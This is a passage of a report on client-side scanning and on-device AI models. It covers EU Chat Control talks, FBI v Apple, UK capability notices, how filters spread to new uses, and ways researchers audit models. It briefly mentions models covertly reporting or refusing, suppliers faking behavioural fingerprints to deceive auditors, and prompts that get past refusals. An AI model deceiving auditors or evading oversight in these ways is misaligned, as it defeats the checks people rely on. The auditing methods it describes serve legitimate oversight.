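At a negotiating round on 29 September, the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, proposed a compromise between the two positions. Companies would write "search plans" describing their technology and their safeguards against error, and would aim searches at parts of a service or, where possible, at individual users. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the round ended without agreement on private messages. The Council feared that searching only suspects' messages would find less abuse material than companies find now. That is probably true, since a company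 that searches everyone's messages can find offenders whom nobody suspected. Opponents reply that searching the messages of people whom nobody suspects is mass surveillance. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text permitting it would fail in court.

The law's effect on on-device scanning depends on how it treats encrypted messages. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude them, which France described in November as a concession by the governments. That agreement then came into doubt. On 1 December the French news service Contexte published a leaked document on the latest negotiating positions. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that Ireland now proposes to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning.

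Removing that clause would not force Signal or WhatsApp to install a scanner. But a messaging company could argue that the law allowed it to scan on its users' phones, and governments could press companies to do so. The users would not have volunteered to have their messages searched, and the association's president, Stefan von Raumer, objects that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because the company does it voluntarily.

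Also on 1 December, Patrick Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) announced an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF, by contrast, told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk without an agreement soon. The charity has also described matching known images as effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. That defence is weaker for detecting new images and grooming, which relies on a classifier's predictions.

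The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the final round of negotiations. Reuter, writing that afternoon, mentions no decision and says it is far from certain that the negotiators will finish on 8 December as planned. If they fail to agree, the current scanning would not end, because the temporary regulation applies until April 2028.

### The FBI's request for a special version of iOS

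British and European politicians have publicly debated scanning. A government may also want a vendor to change the software on one person's device. The best-documented attempt to get such a change is the FBI's 2016 case against Apple.

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c, but could not unlock it. The phone made users wait longer after repeated wrong passcodes, and it might have been set to erase its data after ten wrong attempts. Without those protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes in just over 13 minutes, since an iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check each one.

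On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI enter passcode guesses on an iPhone electronically, without delays between guesses and without the phone erasing its data. The FBI could not use its own software because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. The order required Apple's software to contain the phone's unique identifier and work on no other device. Changing the identifier would have invalidated the signature.

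This was a targeted update restricted to one phone, and the restriction was a real safeguard against theft or reuse. Apple mainly objected that similar orders could follow for other phones. Manhattan's district attorney said at the time that his office held 175 iPhones it could not open. If Apple had to produce such software regularly, more employees would handle it and a mistake or leak would become more likely.

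The legal dispute was mainly about the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. Courts applying it consider, among other things, how much an order would burden a company that has done nothing wrong. Apple estimated that complying would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech.

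The government withdrew its request on 28 March, after someone else had found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided the question. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had already ruled that the Act did not allow the government to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. The case therefore left unsettled whether an American court can compel a vendor to sign a weakened update.

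Apple's argument about the burden would be weaker for some changes to an AI model. Writing a new version of an operating system takes weeks, but adding an entry to a detector's target list or changing a remote setting may take minutes. If the phone already has a detector and a way to report matches, a court might not consider the remaining work a serious burden, though Apple's other objections would still apply.

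### Technical capability notices

The American order was public from the day the judge signed it, but in Britain Apple could have received a comparable order and been forbidden to disclose it.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities still need a separate warrant to read messages. Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge serving as a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company may ask for a review, but it needs the home secretary's permission to disclose that the notice exists.

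Parliament strengthened the system in 2024. While a review is under way, a company may not make changes that would reduce the authorities' existing access. The government can also require some companies to tell it in advance about product changes that could affect access, so it can object before a new security feature is released.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported, based on a leak, that the British government had issued Apple a notice the month before, ordering it to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. The order included the data of users in other countries. Its target was Advanced Data Protection, the optional end-to-end encryption that Apple had announced when it cancelled its photo-scanning plan. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. Bergmann describes this as a choice to withdraw it instead of building in a back door. Because Apple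 withdrew the feature openly, British users could see that they had lost protection.

Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, but published little beyond the names of the parties.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users' data. The change met the American objection that the order affected Americans, but did nothing for people in Britain. By policy, the Home Office neither confirms nor denies that a particular notice exists, so these details come from leaks, Gabbard and the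 tribunal.

### Secret orders and AI models

No public evidence shows that a government has secretly ordered a vendor to change an on-device AI model. The known disputes were over passcodes and stored data, which were more useful to investigators at the time than a classifier would have been.

British notices can require companies to be ready to help with equipment interference, the legal term for official hacking of devices. Altering the model or target list on a suspect's phone could plausibly count as equipment interference, though no public ruling has tested this. In China, the Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* notes.

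The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none, because an order is more likely to become public when the company resists it. The public learned of the notice to Apple through a leak, and Apple then fought it and withdrew a feature that people had been using. A company that quietly complied would produce none of these signs. Secrecy rules would bar its staff from mentioning the order and require the company to omit it from any published report on government requests.

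A secret order may still have visible effects. If a government had a new category added to a filter on every phone, anyone could notice by testing the right pictures or words before and after the update. If the change went to only one person's phone, researchers testing other phones would not find it. Monitoring a phone's connections might expose a model that secretly reported its results, since it would have to send data at some point, but not a model that only refused requests or left something out.

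## Whether scanning spreads beyond its first purpose

A government that wants phones to search for something new has less to ask of a vendor if the phones already have a scanner. Many opponents of client-side scanning therefore object even to a scanner that looks only for child sexual abuse material. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) make this case most fully in *Bugs in our Pockets*. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography. They write that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They expect courts to order the blocking of intimate pictures posted without consent, and copyright owners to sue next.

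Their argument has five steps:

1. Nearly every device has the scanner.
2. Changing what it looks for is cheap, and outsiders can hardly see the change.
3. Someone with power over the vendor will want to change it.
4. The vendor cannot reliably refuse.
5. So the scanner's scope will grow.

The main reply comes from Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its cybersecurity arm. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, they accept that people could misuse a scanner but think fairly simple safeguards would deal with the risk. They say they are not stating government policy.

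### Scanning on a device and on a server

Companies have searched uploads on their servers for years, but Abelson and colleagues argue that searching on the phone is worse, mainly because it can reach more. A server can search only what people send to it, usually after they have agreed to terms that allow the search, while a scanner on the phone could also reach notes, drafts and photos that the owner never meant to send anyone. Apple's plan covered only photos on their way to iCloud, but a small software change would have let the same scanner search everything else on the phone. A company that scans on its servers would first have to get those files off the phone.

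The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and the police need a warrant for one. Abelson and colleagues regard the expense as a protection because it forces officers to choose whom to search. If every phone had a scanner, searching everyone would be cheap and would require neither a warrant nor suspicion.

Levy and Robinson reply that a corrupted target list could expose people's pictures on a server too, and that society has tolerated this risk for years. They add that antivirus and fraud-detection programs already search devices and sometimes incriminate the owner. They also cite a 2021 survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which over 75% considered detecting child sexual abuse on a platform at least as important as personal privacy.

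The survey is weak evidence about attitudes to scanning on phones, because people who accept searches of a platform may not accept searches of files they have never sent. Levy and Robinson are right that a corrupted list is dangerous wherever the scanning happens, but scanning on a phone can also reach those unsent files.

### Installing a scanner and changing its target

Whether nearly every device would have the scanner depends on where vendors put it. If one messaging app scans, people who object can switch to another, and Abelson and colleagues expect motivated groups to do so. Levy and Robinson mostly have scanners inside individual apps in mind, and they expect each service to write its own to suit the harms found there. In one of their examples, a language model on the phone notices signs of grooming, warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation. A scanner in the operating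 system is harder to avoid. The first premise therefore fits Britain's current plan to block nudity across whole devices much better than it fits a feature in one app.

China went furthest, ordering that all PCs sold there from 2009 include a program called Green Dam. Its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam is good evidence that a compulsory scanner can have undisclosed targets, but because the political terms were there from the start, it is poor evidence that scanning expands gradually.

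The work needed to expand scanning depends on what someone wants to add. Putting a religious leader's picture on a list of images takes no new code. Searching text as well as pictures takes a software update, and the results may be poor. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang. Abelson and colleagues point out that putting such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers, so targets that are easy to add can still produce reports that take a lot of work to handle.

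Outsiders would struggle to notice a new entry because a list of abuse images has to stay secret. Levy and Robinson propose that the world's child-protection charities agree on one list and publish its root hash, as Apple had planned to do for its own list. The system would reject any query to a database that did not match this hash. Outside auditors would examine the list to confirm that it contained only child abuse images. The law would have to change to allow this. Their audit would go further than the one Apple planned, in which the auditor would not have seen the pictures.

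These measures would make it much harder for one employee or one government to add an image secretly. But the root hash changes whenever a charity adds a newly discovered abuse image, so the public would still depend on the auditors to spot a suspicious addition. A hash function with a hidden second purpose could mislead the auditors. Levy and Robinson also want services to consider classifiers, which have no list of entries to check. An audit also can't stop an expansion that a legislature orders openly, because the auditors would then check the list against the new law.

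### Demand for a wider search, and the power to refuse it

There is plenty of evidence that governments want wider searches. In 2020 the European Union was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Some requests would come from kinder motives. NCMEC also looks for missing children, so someone might reasonably ask for face recognition to help find them. In the journal version, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) add that blocking a known intimate picture could be seen as reducing harm to the victim. An expansion may therefore be popular, and its supporters may be right about its benefits.

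Levy and Robinson take this possibility seriously. They imagine that a regulator with duties beyond child safety could legally but covertly use the database to find terrorism images. They are less worried about oppressive governments, because they know of no law that would let such a government compel NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation to add a picture. This is somewhat reassuring about the charities, but less so about vendors, because they sell phones and employ people in many countries.

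Abelson and colleagues expect vendors to eventually comply with the demands of countries where they have substantial sales or staff. They point out that Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. In 2021 Apple also removed a voting app linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. But it resisted the FBI's order and the British notice. This record supports the premise that a vendor cannot reliably refuse. Such a vendor may still refuse, so the premises do not establish that the scope of scanning will grow.

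Human reviewers have another chance to refuse. Levy and Robinson explain that at most companies a moderator checks a match, then NCMEC does, then the national police do. Like the review Apple planned, these checks help against a secret addition but not against a law that requires companies to report the new material.

### From abuse images to counterfeit watches

Earlier filters provide some evidence of whether a tool built for a narrow purpose is later used for others. In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, adopted Cleanfeed to block child abuse images on the web. Cleanfeed ran in BT's network, not on customers' computers, but it also raised the question of what else it might be used to block. McIntyre (2011) recalls in *Newzbin2* that there was an obvious risk even then that copyright owners would try to have it extended. A BT director said that the company would "simply cancel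 the project" if pressure to extend it became too great, and thought BT was unlikely to be sued.

In July 2011 six film studios won a High Court order requiring BT to block Newzbin2, a website that helped people download pirated films. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces the studios' draft order, which allowed BT to comply by using Cleanfeed. The judge, Richard Arnold, reasoned that the order was clear because BT already used the technology "for a different purpose". BT accepted that the blocking was feasible and did not suggest it would cost too much. A film industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had Cleanfeed. By then, BT could not have avoided blocking the site by cancelling Cleanfeed, because the draft required it to block the site by some means.

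BT also warned that a flood of similar requests would follow. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) reports that Arnold considered this fear unfounded, because applications took effort and money and copyright owners would concentrate on the worst sites. Three years later, Arnold described a series of further orders in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014). The providers had stopped opposing them, so the court had granted most after considering the applications on paper.

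That 2014 case concerned six websites selling counterfeit Cartier, Montblanc and IWC goods. A British statute provided for blocking orders over copyright, but none did for trade marks. SCL's *New Kid on the Blocking Order* (2014) reports that Arnold nevertheless found brand owners entitled to such orders. Within ten years, website blocking had spread from child abuse material to counterfeit goods.

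The orders also became more flexible. In a later case, *Sky UK Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc Ors*, the broadcaster Sky proposed to decide for itself when providers would block sites and for how long. The judge worried that this would make it harder for a court to foresee whether the blocking would be proportionate.

This history is the best evidence for the expansion argument, because the judge's reasoning shows how an existing filter made a new use easier to order. It does not prove that copyright blocking depended on Cleanfeed. The copyright provision dated from 2003, before BT adopted Cleanfeed. Without it, a court might still have ordered BT to build a filter, though BT would have had better arguments about cost and feasibility. The expansion also happened in public, under judges' supervision, and the orders were to block websites, not to report the people who tried to visit them.

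### The terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a group of technology companies including Facebook and Microsoft, runs a database of hashes that members use to find copies of terrorist material. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the database had focused on images and videos from groups on a United Nations list, most of them Islamist. In July 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, other publications and web links. It would also draw on lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to cover groups such as the Proud Boys and neo-Nazis.

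GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) lists three alternative grounds for including a hash: the material comes from an entity on the United Nations list, it comes from someone involved in an attack that triggers GIFCT's incident response, or it fits a category such as manifestos or branded terrorist publications. GIFCT later reviewed these criteria again and, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, planned to carry out the resulting recommendations during 2025.

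GIFCT had widened both the subjects and the file types, as Abelson and colleagues would predict, but it did so openly and partly at its critics' request. The Hill's *Tech coalition expands tracking of extremist content* reports that many of the people consulted thought the original scope was too narrow. A list based on the United Nations' designations had largely left out white supremacist violence. The case supports the prediction that target lists grow, but not the fear that governments will secretly turn them against dissidents. It also concerns terrorism, which is harder to define than child abuse, so a list's managers have more reasons to change what the list covers.

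### Banknote detection

One widely used detector has not spread beyond its original purpose. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a system to stop people counterfeiting money with home computers. CBCDG, the central banks' group behind it, says that several leading hardware and software makers adopted the system voluntarily. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that it appeared in the image editor Photoshop CS in October 2003. The central banks supplied the code free, under confidentiality agreements that kept the number of participating companies secret.

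The system relies on a digital watermark in the banknote's artwork. According to Currency News, when someone tries to copy a protected note, the equipment stops and alerts them. The agreement for the technology runs until the end of 2029, and CBCDG still describes its mission as deterring counterfeit currency. Abelson and colleagues themselves cite banknote detection as an example of limiting a system to a specific purpose.

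The design probably explains much of this restraint. The system recognises a document by a watermark already in it, so an official cannot make it recognise an existing protest leaflet just by adding the leaflet to a list. Users also notice when the software stops them copying something, so if it had begun to block other documents, somebody would probably have complained within two decades. A scanner that silently reports matches to a list of images has neither of these limits.

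### What a scanner adds to the power to send updates

Vendors can already install almost anything through an update, so a scanner may seem to give them no new power. Levy and Robinson make a similar point about apps, noting that the makers of operating systems and antivirus programs already have deeper access to a device than a scanner inside an app would. An antivirus company can often run any code it likes on a specific customer's machine. They argue that since society manages those risks, it can manage the risk from scanners.

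The objection is largely right about technical capability. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging service used by drug dealers, by subverting its update server and sending out an altered version of the app. They did not need a scanner. But a scanner gives some power to people other than the vendor. A charity employee, or a hacker who breaks into the charity's computers, cannot sign an iPhone update but might get a picture onto the target list.

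The legal position changes more. A vendor with a working scanner would struggle to argue that a new search was impractical, just as BT struggled once it had Cleanfeed. Abelson and colleagues say that Britain, Australia and the European Union already have laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanning. Those laws are of little use against a company that scans nothing, although Britain can also order some companies to build new capabilities.

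A company without a scanning system must build a detector and a way to report matches, and find people to review them. Once it has these, adding a target may take almost no work until the reports arrive. The addition may also be harder to notice, because researchers can look for a new scanner's code and network traffic, while another encrypted entry in the target list looks like part of a routine update. Levy and Robinson's audits could reduce this problem, and might make the list easier to check than most of the vendor's other software.

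The objection therefore shows that mass searches were already possible without a scanner, but a scanner could still make them easier to order, cheaper to run and harder to detect.

### How likely expansion is

An existing scanner makes a wider search more likely, especially if it has a general target list and a way to report matches. The evidence does not show that this spread is inevitable. Banknote detection has stayed narrow, Apple abandoned its scanning plan before launch, and vendors sometimes refuse governments. But saying only that scanning could spread to new targets is too weak, because a vendor could add a search for those targets without having a scanner first.

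A small increase in the yearly chance of a wider search can matter over time. Suppose that each year a government has a 1% chance of obtaining a wider search without an existing scanner and a 5% chance with one, and that the years are independent. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, without a scanner and 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, with one. These yearly rates are invented, and three well-known precedents are too few to estimate real ones. The precedents are also better evidence of open expansion by courts or list managers than of secret searches for political material.

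If expansion were inevitable, that would largely settle the case against scanning, but a higher probability of expansion has to be weighed against the good that scanning does. Levy and Robinson report that in 2021, reports from technology companies led British police to arrest or interview over 6,500 people and to protect more than 8,700 children. They acknowledge they cannot show how many of these results depended on a particular report. The companies also did most of their scanning on servers, so end-to-end encryption might put such results at risk, but we can't tell from these figures how many a scanner on the phone would preserve.

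## What users and researchers can inspect

People can't tell whether a scanner has gained a new target, or a writing assistant a new bias, unless they can examine the software. This is called auditing, and it covers at least five questions. Answering one may help little with the others. For example, someone can know exactly which model is on a phone without knowing what it detects.

| Question | What an ordinary user can see | What takes an expert |
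|---|---|---|
| Which model is installed? | In some products, a version number | Finding the model file and fingerprinting it |
| Do other people have the same one? | Almost nothing | Comparing fingerprints from many devices |
| What does it look for? | The vendor's description | Reading the lists, code and weights, where they are accessible |
| What does it do with given inputs? | The results of a few tries | Running thousands of chosen inputs |
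| What does it send out? | Privacy settings and, on some devices, a list of connections | Recording the traffic and reading the code that produces it |

### Identifying the model

Chrome shows the version of Gemini Nano on its internal diagnostics page, and Windows lists updates to its AI components in its update history. Android's settings show the version of SafetyCore, but not necessarily the version of its classifier, which is downloaded separately. Televisions usually have a setting to turn content recognition on or off but give no details of the software behind it.

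A version number is only a label the vendor chooses. An expert with access to the model file can compute its cryptographic hash, and if two people's files have the same hash, they have the same weights. They may still get different results, because thresholds, hidden instructions and remote settings are often stored outside that file.

Model hashes can differ between devices without anyone being targeted. Chrome uses different sizes of Gemini Nano, and app developers vary their models too. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) identified 1,883 models in 334 iPhone apps and found that the same app regularly used different models on iPhones and Android phones, so findings about an Android app may not apply to its iPhone version. To show that a vendor had singled someone out, researchers would need hashes from many comparable devices or a public log of everything the vendor had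 released.

### Models inside mobile apps

Many app developers have done nothing to stop outsiders from reading their models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites earlier findings that 41% of apps using machine learning did not protect their models at all, and that researchers could still extract the models from 66% of the apps that did.

The second figure comes from a small test. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) reports that its researchers analysed 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 and obtained the models from 18. That is 62% of the 29, although the study gives 66%, and both percentages exclude the 53 apps in which the feature never ran. The test still revealed a widespread weakness, because developers often reuse models and ways of protecting them. The researchers concluded that 347 apps were affected, counting those that shared both a model and its protection with the 18.

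Encryption protected these models poorly because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. The study found that decrypted copies could stay in memory for a long time. *NeuroDeX* also describes a later tool, DeMistify, that automatically extracted models from apps and got about 83% of them to run. For an audit, running a model is often more useful than reading its weights.

Vendors have since gained better ways to protect models from inspection. Apple has offered app developers built-in model encryption since 2020. Some developers compile a model into processor instructions, which leaves no separate model file to read, though *NeuroDeX* is one of several research tools for recovering models from that form. A vendor could also run a model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. A researcher with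 full control of the operating system would then be unable to read the weights. Large models are difficult to run this way because protected areas have usually had little memory and limited access to the chips that speed up AI.

The 2020 percentages therefore don't show how many models are readable today. In recent cases, outsiders could open SafetyCore's classifier and decrypt Apple's blocklists, but they could only run the newer version of NeuralHash, not explain its design.

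### What reading a model reveals

Reading a file reveals the most when the file is a list of words, such as Xiaomi's, although the list alone does not show what the phone does with a match. An image classifier's file specifies the size of picture it accepts and how many scores it returns, but the scores may have no names, so researchers have to run pictures through the classifier to find out what the scores measure. A language model's file reveals even less, because it may not include the model's task.

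The ordinary code around a model is often more useful to inspect than the model itself. It can show which apps call the model, what they pass to it and whether they send the result anywhere. But it won't reveal what a server does with that result, which remote settings the vendor will switch on later, or what a blinded list like Apple's contains.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 randomly chosen photos through a detector and it flags none. Let *p* be the true share of such photos that it would flag. The chance that all 10,000 pass is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

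*(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0 / 10,000*

The researcher can be 95% confident that the detector flags at most about 3 in 10,000 photos of this kind. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after *n* tests with no flags is about 3/*n*.

This result is useful evidence against broad flagging. If an update had made the detector flag one in every 1,000 holiday photos, the chance of seeing no flags would be about 1 in 22,000. But the bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows many flags on a large service. People send an estimated 4.5 billion pictures daily over encrypted services, and flagging 3 in 10,000 of them would mean 1.35 million flags a day.

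The test provides almost no evidence about whether a detector is aimed at one person. Suppose that person appears in one of every 100 million photos, and that the detector recognises 67% of them, as the dual-purpose models in Jain and colleagues' study did. The chance that 10,000 random photos would expose the detector is about 1 in 15,000. A researcher would need about 450 million photos for a 95% chance. Someone who suspected the right target could probably expose it with five photos of that person. If each photo is an independent test, the chance that the detector would miss all five is only about 0.4%.

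Phrases are even harder to find by chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, so testing 10,000 random ones would cover one in every 10^16. Most of those sequences are nonsense, so a tester would do better to try real slogans, names and headlines, though this helps only if the tester thinks of the right ones.

Assistants are also hard to test because the tester may not know what information they could have reached. Chung and Badhe describe how an auditor might plant a distinctive made-up word in a user's personal mail, tell the assistant to use only work documents, and watch for the word in its answers. In their imagined example, the assistant has 48 opportunities across twelve runs to use forbidden information and never does. They would call this result inconclusive unless the auditor had established in advance which sources and paths the test covered. Even after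 48 clean results, the assistant could still use forbidden information as much as about 6% of the time, or about 22% if results within a run tend to be the same, since there would then be only twelve independent tests.

### Comparing one version with the next

After an update, researchers can compare the old and new model files. If the hashes differ, the change may still be trivial, because compressing a model differently can alter almost every byte, so researchers then need to compare how the two versions behave.

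A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer from each version is a poor test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) recommends collecting many answers from each version and comparing the full range. This can reveal a shift too small to notice in any pair of answers, such as a recommendation that appears in 30% of answers instead of 20%.

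Average scores can hide such shifts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two compressed versions of one model on the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 percentage points apart, but one version alone was right on about 9.1% of the problems and the other alone on about 8.5%, so they differed on more than a sixth of them. Vendors often say a compressed model has lost almost nothing, but the sources examined in the study almost never supported this with a proper test of equivalence. A vendor could truthfully report an unchanged average after an update that changed many individual answers.

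*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper way to find out whether a model has changed at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At minimum randomness, it normally chooses the same token every time it receives the same input, but on some inputs two or more tokens are tied as the most likely, and it may choose any of them. A small change to the model can break the tie. The tester records which tokens appear on such inputs and repeats the test later. A token that appears in one set of answers and never in the other suggests a change. False alarms can be rare, because if two tokens are equally likely, ten answers will all contain the same one only about once in 512 trials.

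To judge whether a change to a model matters, users need to know what changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two versions and proposes a difference in plain words, for instance that the new version is more hesitant about medical questions. The software then tests that proposal on answers it had set aside, without revealing which version wrote which. When many proposals are tested, some will pass by chance, so the method adjusts its standard to keep the expected share of false findings to 5%.

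Researchers developed much of this work for models on servers, where they can see only the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) reviews such tests and notes that the software running a model can change its answers even if the weights stay the same, so different answers do not prove that the model has changed. It also notes that a supplier can make one model imitate another's behavioural fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint does not rule out deception.

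On-device models make the first problem easier, since a researcher can run both versions on one machine with the same software, but the researcher needs a copy of the old version. When a vendor replaces models without notice, as Google does in Chrome, researchers must have saved either the model or a large set of its answers before they knew there would be anything to investigate. They also have to choose the questions, and none of these methods will find a change in how an assistant writes about a border dispute unless someone asks about it.

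### Watching what leaves the device

Users can see a little of their devices' traffic. An iPhone can list the servers each app has recently contacted, and a separate report covers requests that Apple's AI features have sent to Private Cloud Compute. Chung and Badhe point out that the user exports such a report afterwards, so it does not show that anyone was told before the data left.

People sometimes test whether a feature runs locally by switching off the internet connection. If it still works, the model probably runs on the device, but the software could still store its results and send them when the connection returns.

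An expert can record all the traffic from a device over days or weeks. Encryption usually hides the contents but not the destination, timing or amount of data. Those details were enough for the study of Samsung and LG televisions. Researchers can also repeat a session with and without the content that should trigger a detector, and look for extra traffic.

Recording a device's traffic makes large or regular transfers easy to find, but is less useful for proving that the device reports nothing. A single result, such as "nudity: yes", takes up a few bytes, which software could add to a routine diagnostic report hours later. A recording would also miss an identifier hidden in a picture, like the one in Paint.

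Chung and Badhe suggest that organisations with many devices compare each update with the previous release, under the same settings and tasks, and list any new recipients of data. They would record a device that supplied no observations as missing rather than safe. They have not tested how well this works, but it would give investigators a short list of new connections to explain.

### The American law on breaking digital locks

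Researchers who can extract a model may still hesitate to do so because of copyright law. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, generally prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Supporters included a group of academics and HackerOne, which organises rewards for reporting software flaws. They wanted the exemption to cover discrimination, harmful output and other failures of "trustworthiness".

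The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* advised against the exemption, and the government followed that advice. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But the evidence concerned chatbots on companies' servers, where she found that the real obstacles were terms of service and account bans. Opening a new account, slowing requests to stay within a limit and writing a prompt to get past a refusal probably do not count as circumvention. An exemption would therefore not have solved the researchers' problem, and it might have implied that these methods were otherwise illegal.

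The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part and supported the petition. It argued that using a prompt to make a model reveal its hidden instructions could be circumvention, and that researchers' fear of the law was real. Perlmutter replied that nobody had given a specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped.

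The decision largely did not examine on-device models. The supporters' wording could have covered phones, televisions and operating systems. This worried the groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, because manufacturers were adding AI to players and televisions. But the supporters offered no evidence about such devices, so Perlmutter limited the analysis to online services.

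The reasoning that reassured chatbot researchers may not help someone with an encrypted model on a phone, because the law's definition of circumvention expressly includes decrypting an encrypted work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for independent AI research, and that other anti-hacking laws may also apply. The Copyright Office said nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects a model's weights. It thought that at least some of the programs around a model, such as those that filter requests and answers, probably are protected.

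A vendor that encrypts a model can create a legal barrier to inspecting it as well as a technical one. Researchers can open an ordinary readable model file without bypassing any protection, but they may need legal advice before examining an encrypted one, even if an expert could defeat the encryption in an afternoon.

An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. It is more useful for checking whether a scanner leaks photos than for checking whether it treats political slogans differently. The telecommunications agency asked the Copyright Office to interpret "security" broadly enough to include biased or discriminatory outputs, but Perlmutter declined.

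In the round now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs fuller review, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security exemption should therefore continue. The deadline for proposing new exemptions passed in August, and the office has grouped the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The 2024 petition lacked evidence about phones and televisions. Any new exemption would apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

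### Permission from vendors and European rules

Researchers can avoid some of this risk by working with the vendor's permission. Apple lends approved security researchers special iPhones that let them run their own tools with deep access to the system. Participants must keep the phones on their premises and promptly report any vulnerability they find. These terms suit a search for security flaws better than an investigation of Apple itself, because Apple chooses who takes part and can decline to renew a loan.

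Many vendors also pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. These programmes usually define what counts as a vulnerability, and behaviour that the model's maker intended may not qualify. If a researcher found that an assistant consistently left out one side of an argument, the finding might be important but not count as a vulnerability.

European law gives users a somewhat firmer right to observe software. Under the EU's 2009 software directive, anyone who may lawfully use a program may also observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract cannot take that right away. This supports black-box testing and comparing an app's behaviour before and after an update. It is less clear whether the right extends to decrypting a file of model weights, which may not count as a computer program.

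The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study risks to society by requesting internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. This could help someone investigate how a large social network recommends posts, but it does not give researchers a general right to examine an operating system or a classifier on a phone.

In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, proposes a broader rule, a compulsory research exception to copyright across the EU. Neither contracts nor technical locks could override the exception, and it would also cover partnerships with companies. If adopted, it could remove much of the doubt about extracting models for study, but it would not oblige vendors to help.

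### Secrecy and access

Vendors have good reason not to publish everything, because someone with a copy of a detector can keep editing a forbidden picture until the detector misses it. This argument is strong for a detector on a server, but weaker for one already on millions of phones, where people can extract it, as they quickly did with NeuralHash. Legal barriers are also more likely to stop a university, whose lawyers review the terms, than a criminal trying to evade detection.

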